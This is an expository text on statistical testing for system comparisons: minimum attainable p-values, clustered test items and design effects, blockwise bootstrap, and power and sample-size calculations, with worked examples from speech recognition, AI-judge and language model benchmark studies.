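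Even a unanimous result leaves some doubt about which system is better. If B wins all m disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for its true share of wins runs from 0.025^(1/m) to 1. The lower end is 48% for five disagreements, so the interval includes an even split. It rises to 54% for six disagreements and 63% for eight.

### The limit on W

The Gillick–Cox matched-pairs test doesn't toss coins, so its floor has to come from the formula for W. Let n be the number of segments and k the number on which the two systems make different numbers of errors. As before, S is the sum of the differences and Q is the sum of their squares. Squaring the formula for W gives

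W² = S²(n − 1) / (nQ − S²)

For a given Q, this is largest when S² is as large as possible. The average of the k non-zero differences is S/k and the average of their squares is Q/k. A variance cannot be negative, so Q/k must be at least (S/k)², which means that S² is at most kQ. It equals kQ only if all k differences have the same size and sign. Putting kQ in place of S² makes Q cancel:

W² ≤ k(n − 1) / (n − k)

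When n is much larger than k, the right-hand side is about k, so W can be at most about the square root of the number of segments that differ. If only one segment differs, the limit is exactly 1 and the p-value is 0.32, even if one system dropped twenty words in that segment.

If four segments out of 1,000 differ, the limit is 4 × 999 / 996 = 4.01. W can therefore reach 2.00, which gives a p-value of 0.045, although no exact test can go below 0.125 on four differences. These are the floors for 1,000 segments:

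| Segments that differ | Exact tests | Mid-p test | Matched-pairs test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 0.0045 |
| 11 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 | 0.00086 |
| 20 | 0.0000019 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000063 |

With up to eleven differences, the matched-pairs test can give a smaller p-value than the exact tests. At twelve, the smallest possible p-values are almost equal, and beyond that the exact tests can give smaller ones. The plain chi-square version of McNemar's test behaves almost the same way as the matched-pairs test. It gives 0.046 for a 4–0 split, which the continuity correction raises to 0.13.

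Jurafsky and Martin's rule that n should be above about 50 doesn't prevent the problem, since 1,000 segments satisfy it, but it does protect against larger errors in small test sets. If six of eight segments differ, W² can be as high as 6 × 7 / 2 = 21. The normal approximation then gives a p-value of 0.000005, while the smallest possible exact p-value is 0.031. If every segment differs by the same amount, the standard deviation is zero and W is infinite. A researcher should check how many segments differ (k) as well as n, and use an exact permutation test on the segment differences when k is below about twelve.

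A p-value of 0.045 from four differing segments is misleading. If the systems are equally good and each of four equal differences is as likely to favour one as the other, all four will favour the same system in one comparison out of eight, and the matched-pairs test will call every such result significant. As with the mid-p test, other test sets compensate for this, because the test can never find a significant difference when three or fewer segments differ. If the number of differing segments follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of five, and all the differences are the same size, the overall false-alarm rate is about 4.6%. Someone who uses the test routinely will therefore raise about the intended number of false alarms, but for a single comparison that depends on four segments, 0.125 is the more accurate figure.

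The p-value reaches its lower limit only when the differences are equal. If B makes one fewer error than A on three segments and five fewer on a fourth, rather than one fewer on all four, its lead grows from four errors to eight, but W falls to 1.51 and the p-value rises to 0.13.

The paired t-test uses the same formula, so the same limit applies to t. With graded scores, the differences can all be non-zero and nearly equal, and then the limit hardly restricts the result. Three differences of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 give a t of 17.3 and a p-value of 0.003, whereas the exact permutation test cannot go below 0.25. The t-test's p-value is smaller because the test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and three differences are too few to check that assumption.

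The bootstrap is similarly optimistic. Suppose again that the test set has 1,000 segments, and that B makes one fewer error than A on four of them and the same number on the rest. A resampled test set omits all four with probability 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1.8%. B has fewer errors in the other 98.2% of resamples and A never does, so the middle 95% of the resampled differences excludes zero.

### Floors that come from the software

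If a permutation test draws R random combinations of signs instead of listing them all, and r of them give a total at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value has the same form as in Yeh's example:

p = (r + 1) / (R + 1)

The floor is therefore 1 / (R + 1), or 0.001 for 999 random combinations and 0.0001 for 9,999.

Many programs report r / R instead of (r + 1) / (R + 1), which gives zero if no random combination is at least as extreme as the real result. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain the mistake in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*. Testing every combination can never give a p-value of zero, because the real one is always included, and testing only some of them cannot provide stronger evidence than testing them all. If the two systems are interchangeable, the real combination is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all R + 1, so it comes top with probability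 1 / (R + 1) rather than zero.

According to Phipson and Smyth, most published permutation p-values are too low by about 1/R. At the 0.05 level, this hardly matters. With R = 1,000 random combinations, r/R is at most 0.05 when r is 50 or less, which happens in 51 out of 1,001 comparisons of equal systems, or 5.1%. At the 0.0001 level, only r = 0 gives a significant result, but this happens in one out of 1,001 comparisons, about ten times as often as it should. Researchers use such strict levels when they make many comparisons at once. Phipson and Smyth worry most about p-values of zero in this setting, because a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction for multiple comparisons.

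*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added ones is exact if the random combinations are all distinct and none is equivalent to the real one. Programs that allow repeats get a slightly larger p-value than necessary, which is a safe error.

Drawing more combinations lowers only the floor that comes from sampling. If B wins all eight disagreements, about 78 of every 10,000 random combinations will be just as one-sided, so the p-value stays close to 0.0078 however many combinations the program draws. If B wins all 30 disagreements, the exact p-value is about 0.000000002, but a program that draws 9,999 combinations will almost certainly report 0.0001.

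The way results are printed can also limit how small a reported p-value gets. NIST's tables from 1993 give no p-values. Its sc_stats program can print them, but the smallest it shows is "<0.001". That is enough for a single comparison, but not always for a whole table. The main 1993 test compared eleven systems, or 55 pairs. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, would require a p-value of 0.0009 or less for each pair, and "<0.001" does not show whether a result meets this. With ten speakers, the sign and Wilcoxon tests could not give a p-value below 0.002, so no pair could meet the corrected threshold on those tests.

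### Forty-eight comparisons on eight recordings

A recent study of AI judges had a more severe form of the same problem. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could replace human listeners in rating calls handled by a customer-support voice agent. In one part of the study, they damaged good recordings in six ways, such as by adding noise or removing a fraction of a second of speech. The model and three people then rated the recordings from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including clarity and naturalness.

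The model caught a defect if its rating was at least one point lower than for the undamaged recording, and the people caught it if their average rating fell by that much. Six kinds of damage and eight qualities make 48 comparisons, each with at most eight recordings.

Sayyad and colleagues first used confidence intervals that treat the two sets of ratings as independent, and found a significant difference in seven of the 48 comparisons. They then ran exact McNemar tests, and only two of the seven remained significant. In both, the people caught the defect in all eight recordings and the model caught it in none. One was the effect of clipping (cutting off the loudest peaks of the sound) on audio clarity, and the other was the effect of noise on the pronunciation of details such as names and numbers.

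All seven results were at their floor:

| Split of the disagreements | Number of comparisons | Exact p-value | Mid-p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| 5–0 | 3 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 4–0 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The mid-p test would have found five of them significant instead of two. The 5–0 results were not significant under the exact test because they needed a sixth disagreement in the same direction. Sayyad and colleagues say the exact test requires a unanimous split with so few recordings, but the 5–0 splits were already unanimous.

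The study made no correction for the number of comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction, the threshold would have been 0.05 / 48, or about 0.001. The smallest p-value that eight recordings can give is more than seven times as high, so no comparison could have passed, even if the model had missed every defect that the people caught. Each comparison would have needed at least eleven recordings. A permutation test would also have needed at least 959 random combinations, which give a smallest possible p-value of 1/960, exactly the threshold.

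The Bonferroni correction is too strict here, though, because it treats all 48 tests as possible false alarms. The published detection rates imply that the model and the people disagreed on at most five recordings in each of the other 46 comparisons, too few for the exact test to find a significant difference. Given those numbers of disagreements, only two tests could have raised a false alarm, and the chance that at least one of them would split 8–0 by luck, in either direction, is at most 2 × 0.0078, or 0.016. Robert Tarone proposed a correction based on this reasoning in 1990, and both results would pass it. The evidence that the model misses these two defects is therefore fairly strong, despite the small number of recordings.

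The same minimum p-values weaken the study's favourable finding. Its abstract says that the model was at least as sensitive as the people in 45 of the 48 comparisons, but acknowledges that most of these results come from tests with too little power to show parity. The problem is worse for the exact test, which could only have returned "not significant" in 46 of the 48 comparisons.

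## What if the test items are related to one another?

The tests described so far assume that items, or segments, are independent. Many test sets break that assumption because their items come in clusters, such as one speaker's utterances or the questions on one passage. A recogniser that handles a speaker's accent badly will probably make extra errors in most of that speaker's utterances, so another utterance from the same speaker adds less information than one from a new speaker. A test that ignores this clustering underestimates the standard error, and its p-values are too low.

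### The design effect

Suppose that every cluster has m items, that each item's score has variance σ², and that any two scores in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a cluster's total is then the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With independent items, it would be just mσ². Statisticians call the extra factor the design effect:

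design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × within-cluster correlation

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent items that would be equally informative. If 1,000 items come in 100 clusters of ten and the correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the effective sample size is 357. The true standard error is √2.8, or 1.67, times the usual estimate, and a test at the 0.05 level that ignores the clusters finds a difference where there is none about 24% of the time. If the correlation were 1, the effective sample size would be 100.

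When clusters differ in size, the cluster size in the formula should be averaged over items, which gives a larger number than averaging over clusters. If 500 items are in clusters of 5 and another 500 are in clusters of 25, the average size is 15 over the 1,000 items but only 8.3 over the 120 clusters.

### Four speakers, 25 sentences each

BBN's 100 sentences in the March 1987 DARPA test came from four speakers. Pallett first described the sentences as randomly chosen, but later explained that they were typically the first 25 on each speaker's tape, recorded one after another. If results on sentences from the same speaker had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, and the 100 sentences would give as much information as about 45 independent ones.

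More sentences from the same four people would have helped very little. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by the correlation, here 4 / 0.05 = 80, however many items each cluster has. One sentence from each of 100 speakers would have been more informative than thousands from these four. The June 1988 test had 25 sentences from each of 12 speakers, which raises the limit to 240.

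Using consecutive sentences also over-represented careful speech. Pallett noticed that people tended to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually towards the end, and the test used the first 25 sentences. This bias affects all the speakers in the same way, so it doesn't appear in the variation between them, and no correction for clustering can allow for it. Pallett advised choosing sentences at random from the whole session in future tests.

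### Related scores and related differences

A paired test uses the differences between two systems' scores, so its design effect depends on the correlation between differences in the same cluster. This can be much lower than the correlation between the scores themselves, because subtracting one system's score from the other's cancels the difficulty that items in a cluster share.

In the running example, A alone is wrong on 30 of 1,000 items, B alone is wrong on 10 and both are wrong on 70. Suppose the items are questions on 100 passages, ten on each, and that the 70 shared errors are all on the same seven passages. To allow for clusters, add up the differences within each passage and divide the overall total of 20 by the square root of the sum of the squared passage totals. This is the approximation S / √Q from the Gillick–Cox test, with passages as the segments. The result depends on how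 the disagreements are spread over the other 93 passages:

| Where the 40 disagreements fall | Standard error of A's error rate, relative to independent items | Sum of squared passage totals | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on each of 40 passages | 2.6 times as large | 40 | 3.16 | 0.0016 |
| A's in threes on ten passages, B's in twos on five | 2.8 times as large | 110 | 1.91 | 0.057 |

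In both cases, A's scores on the same passage have a correlation of about 0.7, so its error rate is very uncertain. In the first case, the differences between the two systems' scores are not clustered, so McNemar's test is still valid. In the second, the differences within a passage have a correlation of about 0.2, which is enough to make the result non-significant.

### Averaging within clusters

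The simplest remedy is to average the differences within each cluster and treat each average as a single observation. Williams did this when comparing classifiers on videos of caged mice. For each second of video, the classifier decided whether a given mouse was visible. The 20,343 decisions in the test set came from only 60 two-minute snippets with up to three mice in each, or 176 combinations of a snippet and a mouse. A mouse that is hidden in one second is usually still hidden in the next, so the seconds are far from independent.

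Williams scored each classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, averaged the scores within each combination, and ran paired t-tests on the 176 differences. Logistic regression did much better than a support vector machine (t = 7.06) but did not differ significantly from a small neural network (t = 0.87, p = 0.38).

Treating the seconds as independent would probably have made the second result significant. Each combination has about 116 seconds, so a correlation of only 0.036 gives a design effect of 5.1. Ignoring that correlation would multiply t by √5.1, raising it from 0.87 to 1.96, the two-sided 5% threshold. Williams describes the seconds as heavily correlated, so t would probably have risen further.

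Williams calls averaging a conservative solution, but it loses very little when the clusters are about the same size, because the average of the cluster averages is then close to the overall average. A bigger concern is that the mice in a snippet shared a cage and could hide one another, so the snippet may be the safest unit, which would leave 60 observations. When clusters differ greatly in size, averaging also changes what the test measures, because a passage with two questions counts as much as one with 30.

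### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors keep every item at its original weight. Miller recommends them for language model evaluations with related questions. For a single model's score, the formula adds a term to the ordinary variance:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If the scores within clusters are unrelated, the products average about zero and the ordinary standard error remains. If the scores within clusters are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation.

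Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions on each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
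| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring DROP's ratio of 3.05 gives a design effect of 9.3, so its 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. RACE-H has only three or four questions on each passage, which limits its design effect. For MGSM, where every cluster has ten questions, the ratio implies a within-cluster correlation of 0.28.

These ratios apply to the score of one model. For a comparison, Miller uses the same method on the differences. If D is the total for a cluster after subtracting the average difference from each item's difference, the formula simplifies to

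clustered SE of the difference = √(sum of D² over all clusters) / n

Miller's shortcut computes the standard error of the difference from the two models' standard errors and the correlation between their scores. When questions are clustered, that correlation has to be between cluster totals, and using the correlation between single questions can give the wrong result. In Miller's invented comparison on MGSM, the two models differ by 2.7 points and have clustered standard errors of 1.6 and 1.5. The question-level correlation of 0.37 gives a standard error of 1.7 for the difference, which is therefore not significant. If the same problems were hard for both models, the cluster totals might have a correlation of 0.8, which would reduce the standard error to 1.0 and make the difference significant.

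For items scored as right or wrong, CRAN's R package *clust.bin.pair* provides four versions of McNemar's test that adjust for clusters.

### Resampling whole blocks of speech

The bootstrap can also account for clusters by resampling them whole, as Bisani and Ney did with speakers. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* extends this to any blocks of related utterances and keeps the other steps of Bisani and Ney's procedure the same.

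The paper tested the method on simulated data with 3,000 utterances of 100 words and true WERs of 10.0% and 9.5%. These are some of the results for 95% confidence intervals:

| Utterances per block | Correlation | Design effect | Ordinary bootstrap intervals containing the true difference | Blockwise intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 76.9% | 94.0% |
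| 30 | 0.1 | 3.9 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 12.6 | 41.2% | 95.9% |

The simulation generated the two systems' errors independently, so a block that was hard for one system was not also hard for the other, and nothing cancelled in the differences. Real comparisons should have lower correlations. The paper also compared two real recognisers, using recorded conversations and the AMI collection of meetings:

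| Test set | Utterances | Blocks | Fall in WER | Ordinary standard error | Blockwise standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 13,987 | 235 | 1.47 points | 0.074 | 0.116 |
| AMI meetings | 25,741 | 135 | 1.80 points | 0.067 | 0.153 |

Both increases imply a correlation of only about 0.02 between differences. But the average block in the meetings has 191 utterances, so even this small correlation more than doubles the standard error. The improvements were large enough to remain highly significant. A gain of 0.2 points on the meetings would have had a p-value of 0.003 with the ordinary bootstrap, but 0.19 with the blockwise one.

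Even 0.153 may be too small, because each block was one speaker in one meeting, and the smallest independent unit may be a whole meeting. The 135 blocks come from only about 34 meetings. Choosing the blocks is often difficult, and Liu and Peng (2023), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, warn that the choice can make the conclusions subjective. They propose estimating from the data which utterances are related. Without such an estimate, an experimenter should choose the blocks before seeing any p-values, and use the larger ones if in doubt.

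### When there are only a few clusters

All of these remedies estimate chance variation from the differences between clusters, so they need a reasonable number of clusters. With only a few, clustered standard errors tend to be too small, and the usual cut-off of 1.96 is too low. A better cut-off comes from the t distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters. If the clusters are of equal size and their totals are normally distributed, Miller's formula gives these false-alarm rates:

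| Clusters | False alarms with a cut-off of 1.96 | Cut-off from the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 3.18 |
| 12 | 9% | 2.20 |
| 50 | 6% | 2.01 |

The formula also lacks a small correction that the t-test includes, so its result should be multiplied by √(K / (K − 1)), where K is the number of clusters, before the cut-offs in the last column are used. Very unequal clusters make the problem worse, because one large cluster can dominate the estimate.

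A permutation test that swaps the two systems' labels on whole clusters does not assume normality, but its smallest possible p-value depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of items.

### When clustering hardly affects the comparison

Clustering matters little if the clusters are small, if they affect both systems equally, or if the difference between the systems is very large. In *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*, Zhu (2020) gives an example where the difference is large relative to the noise, comparing two Czech–English translation systems on 3,005 sentences from 113 news articles. Resampling whole articles gave a p-value below 0.001, as did three tests that treated the sentences as independent.

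*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions from 14 subjects. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.28 points in an ordinary paired test and 1.30 points in an analysis that included effects for subjects and questions. This is weak evidence that clustering was harmless, because the second analysis assumes that a hard subject is equally hard for all six models, so the effect of the subject cancels in every comparison. It has no term for a model that is unusually good at one subject, such as chemistry, whereas Miller's formula for differences would include that kind of variation.

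Whether to treat subjects as clusters depends on the conclusion the experimenter wants to draw. Robinson (2020) describes the view that the decision to cluster depends on how researchers sample observations and assign treatments. In a paired comparison, both systems answer every item, so only the sampling matters. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects in total, and a claim about those 14 does not require treating them as a random sample. Passages and speakers are different because researchers nearly always want their conclusions to apply to new ones.

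### Counting every word as an item

The same distinction matters when researchers apply McNemar's test to tokens, the single words or punctuation marks in a text. Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MAMELOSHNLM*, trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B further on Yiddish and compared the result with the original. One task was to give the dictionary form of each word in 929 sentences, which contained 7,499 tokens. They ran exact McNemar tests on several types of word, with each token as a separate item:

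| Type of word | Tokens | Only the Yiddish model right | Only the original right | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past participles with *ge-* | 236 | 110 | 2 | 10.2 |
| Forms of the definite article | 291 | 55 | 18 | 4.3 |
| Forms of "to be" | 460 | 63 | 12 | 5.9 |
| Forms of "to have" | 163 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

As in speech recognition, one mistake can affect several words in a sentence. This probably matters little for the articles, since 291 of them in 929 sentences cannot form many large clusters. If the average article shared its sentence with one other and their differences had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 1.5, and z would fall from 4.3 to 3.5. For simplicity, Zhu also treated tokens as independent when comparing two programs that divide sentences into phrases. Of the 49,389 tokens, one program alone was right on 994 and the other alone on 476, so the difference would have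 been non-significant only with a design effect above 47.

Tokens can also form clusters because they are the same word. Each of the 291 articles is *di*, *dem* or *dos*, and a model that has learned the dictionary form of *dem* will tend to get it right everywhere. If the three forms counted as clusters, a correlation of 0.04 would be enough to make the result non-significant. But they are the only inflected forms of the article in the test, so there is no need to treat them as a sample when making a claim about how well the models handle these forms in new sentences.

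Katz and colleagues make a broader claim about verbs. They use "to be" as an example of an irregular verb and "to have" as a regular one, and conclude that the Yiddish model's advantage is greatest where a word's form gives little clue to its dictionary entry. For a conclusion about irregular verbs in general, the unit is the verb, so the 460 tokens of "to be" count as only one observation. The past participles are better evidence, because they probably come from many different verbs, and the Yiddish model's advantage on them was much larger.

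## How many test items are enough?

A test set is large enough if the significance test is likely to detect the smallest difference that matters to the experimenter. The test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true error rates differ by a stated amount. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which still means missing a difference of that size one time in five. Power depends on the size of the difference, so 1,000 items may be enough to detect a gap of five percentage points but far too few for a gap of half a point. The calculations below assume independent items. If the items are clustered, the required number is the calculated number times the design effect.

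### The sample-size formula

If ψ is the share of discordant items in a test set of n items, the standard error of the observed difference in error rates is √(ψ/n) under the null hypothesis. The difference is therefore significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 1.96 × √(ψ/n).

The observed differences actually vary around δ, with a standard error of √((ψ − δ²)/n). In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the average. For 80% power, the cut-off has to be at that point, so

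δ = 1.96 √(ψ/n) + 0.84 √((ψ − δ²)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of items:

n = ( 1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − δ²) )² / δ²

*The POWER Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, takes this formula from a 1987 paper by Connor. Since δ² is usually much smaller than ψ, n is close to 7.85 × ψ / δ². Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes about four times as many items.

In the running example, the error rates are 10% and 8%, so δ is 0.02. The answer depends on how much the systems' errors overlap:

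| Overlap | Discordant items | Items needed for 80% power | Power with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2% | 390 | 99% |
| Large | 4% | 780 | 89% |
| Small | 16.4% | 3,200 | 35% |

For a given gap in error rates, similar systems need fewer test items because their disagreements are more one-sided. If 4% of items are discordant, B wins three out of four disagreements, and about 31 disagreements are enough to detect the imbalance. If 16.4% are discordant, B wins only 56% of them, and detecting the imbalance takes about 530 disagreements.

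But the error rates of similar systems also tend to differ by less, and the formula divides by the square of that difference. In Kübler and colleagues' study, the FP8 version of Llama-3.1 8B disagreed with the original on 8.7% of items. At that rate, a one-sided test would need about 60,000 items for 80% power to detect a loss of 0.3 percentage points, more than twice the 25,282 in the study.

The formula is an approximation that, according to SAS, slightly overestimates the number of items needed. SAS also gives an alternative by Miettinen that is usually more accurate but can underestimate the number. For the example with large overlap, Miettinen's formula gives about 740 items instead of 780. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact version of McNemar's test needs more items than the plain chi-square version.

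### Estimating the disagreement in advance

To use the formula, researchers need to estimate the share of discordant items before running the experiment. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest measuring it on validation data, the items developers use to check a system before the final test. Across pairs of systems submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension benchmark, they found a correlation of 0.99 between the agreement rates on the validation data and on the test data.

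Without such data, an experimenter can assume that the errors are independent, which gives a cautious answer as long as the two systems don't tend to fail on different items. For error rates of 10% and 8%, this assumption gives the 16.4% in the table.

For other tests, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The experimenter writes a program that generates data with the assumed difference, runs the planned test on thousands of generated data sets, and counts how often the result is significant and in the right direction.

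For any test based on a z-score, the smallest difference it can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For the two recognisers compared on the AMI meetings, the blockwise standard error was 0.153 points of WER, so the test could detect a difference of about 0.43 points with that power.

The same shortcut applies to the six small language models that Mandujano Reyes compared on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. With a standard error of 1.28 points, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 3.6 points, but several adjacent models in the ranking were only one or two points apart. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 19,000 questions, more than the 12,032 in the whole benchmark. A Bonferroni correction for the 15 pairs raises the smallest detectable difference to 4.8 points, almost as much as the 5.3 points between the best model and the worst.

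### Counting errors instead of items

When error rates are low, even a large test set can be too small to show a significant difference, because the systems disagree on few items. Suppose system A makes 10 errors on 500 items and system B makes 5, which halves the error rate from 2% to 1%. The p-value is lowest if B makes no new errors. In that case the systems disagree on five items, and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625.

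To reach the 0.05 level, B needs a net gain of at least six items, and more if it makes any new errors:

| New errors by B | A's errors that B must correct | B's total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | impossible |

Six items are 60% of A's errors here, but they would be only 1% if A made 600 errors on a larger test set. In practice, two systems with that many errors would disagree more often, and a net gain of six would not be enough for significance. With 60 disagreements, for example, the exact test requires a split of 39 to 21, a net gain of 18, which is still only 3% of the 600 errors.

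The formula also shows that the number of errors the baseline, A, makes is a better guide to a test set's power than the number of items. To have 80% power to detect a fall in error rate from 2% to 1%, a test needs about 780 items if B makes no new errors and 2,300 if the two systems' errors are independent. For a fall from 20% to 10%, the figures are 76 and 200. In both cases, A makes about 15 errors on the smaller set and 40 to 46 on the larger one.

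Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, gave a rule for handwriting recognition that also depends on the error rate. For recognisers that get about 1% of characters wrong, they recommended testing on at least 10,000 independent characters, which gives about 100 errors. If the best recogniser has an error rate of E on that test set, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, no worse than 1.25 × E, and a difference of 0.3 × E between two recognisers is significant.

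For an error rate E of 1% on 10,000 characters, 0.3 × E is 0.3 percentage points, or 30 errors. If errors are independent, 100 errors against 70 gives a z-score of 2.3 in McNemar's test, which agrees with the rule. But the rule applies to differences already observed. If the true error rates were 1% and 0.7%, a second test set of 10,000 characters would give a significant result only 64% of the time, and 80% power would require about 14,700 characters.

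Guyon and colleagues suggested collecting 100 characters from each of 100 writers. This works only if a recogniser's errors on one writer's characters are nearly unrelated, since even a correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of 2.

### What the benchmarks of 2020 could detect

Card and colleagues applied power calculations to GLUE, a set of language tasks that was then a standard test for new models. For each task, they estimated the smallest gain over the best system of May 2020 that McNemar's test would detect with 80% power. The last column of this table divides that gain by the best system's error rate:

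| Task | Items | Best error rate | Smallest detectable gain | Average gain claimed | Share of errors to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 5.5% | 5.26 points | 1.72 points | 96% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 8.0% | 1.62 | 0.63 | 20% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 2.8% | 1.02 | 0.57 | 36% |
| MNLI, matched (inference) | 9,796 | 8.4% | 0.67 | 0.97 | 8% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 9.0% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 1% |

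On WNLI, the best system made only eight errors, so a new system would have had to correct nearly all of them for the gain to be detectable. SST-2 is slightly larger than MRPC, and a smaller gain in percentage points would have been detectable on it. But the best system made so few errors on SST-2 that a new one would have had to correct over a third of them, compared with a fifth on MRPC.

On all three small tasks, the average gain claimed in papers was well below the smallest detectable gain. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements claimed in 14 papers came from comparisons with adequate power. For most comparisons, they had to predict the rate of disagreement from other models' results, so this percentage is approximate. They suggested that researchers consider no longer using MRPC and SST-2 to compare models.

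They found similar problems outside multiple-choice tasks. A typical machine translation test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a difference of one point in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human one. Studies with human raters had less power. The most common design at one conference in 2019 used three raters and 100 items. With the variation typical of real ratings, this design lacked adequate power unless one system was better by about a fifth of the rating scale.

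### When the normal approximation fails

GLUE has since become too easy for language models, and many of the harder benchmarks that replaced it are small because expert questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists examples such as a mathematics competition with 15 problems, MLE Bench with 75 machine learning tasks and SWE-bench Verified with 500 programming tasks. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent scores is approximately normal, and the usual 95% interval relies on it.

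They tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, generated 200 data sets of each size for every accuracy, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and they missed it more often with fewer questions.

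Intervals based on the standard error fail most obviously when a model answers every question correctly. With 20 out of 20 correct, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 84% to 100% here, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely.

In simulations of two models answering the same questions, the paired results were usually positively correlated. When there were few questions, normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals for the difference in accuracy contained the true value too rarely. A Bayesian method that models the pairing did well, but the main simulation favours it because the true accuracies came from the distribution the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide but generally still at least as reliable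 as the normal-approximation ones.

McNemar's test does not necessarily raise many false alarms on small sets. When Bowyer and colleagues gave both models the same true accuracy, the paired normal and Bayesian intervals performed about equally well. Fagerland and colleagues found that with 10 to 30 pairs, the plain chi-square test exceeded its 5% false-alarm rate in only 3.7% of scenarios, and never by much. The larger problem is that the interval around a real difference can make the size of a gain look more certain than it is.

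Bowyer and colleagues warn in their title against using the normal approximation below "a few hundred datapoints", but they say there is no fixed cut-off. The example with 10 errors and 5 has 500 items, yet the normal interval for the gain, 0.1 to 1.9 points, excludes zero, while the exact p-value is 0.0625. The approximation is poor because the two systems' results differ on only five items. For a single system's error rate, 37steps' *error in error* accounts for this with the rule that the number of items times the error rate should be at least 10. A system with a 1% error rate therefore needs 1,000 items before the normal interval is reasonable.

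### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A non-significant result can be uninformative. Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, built a benchmark of 268 questions that require a model to identify something from clues, look up its properties and do a calculation with them. Each model answered every question three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 20.1% correct and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 18.4%. For McNemar's test, Lee et al. counted a question as correct if at least two of the three answers were right, and got p = 0.243. They describe these two models, together with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, as a statistical tie.

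By majority vote, Opus got 54 questions right and Gemini got 46. The p-value is consistent with only Opus being right on 22 questions and only Gemini on 14. On those counts, Opus's lead of 3.0 points has a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 7.4 points. The data are consistent with the models being equally accurate, but also with Opus being right on about 24% of such questions and Gemini on 17%.

With that rate of disagreement, 268 questions give 80% power only if the true difference is about 6 points or more. This calculation doesn't use the observed lead. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the observed difference, because the result only restates the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%.

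To support a claim that two models are equally good, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would still be negligible, then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that limit in both directions. If the limit were 2 points, this would take about 1,300 questions of the same kind, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

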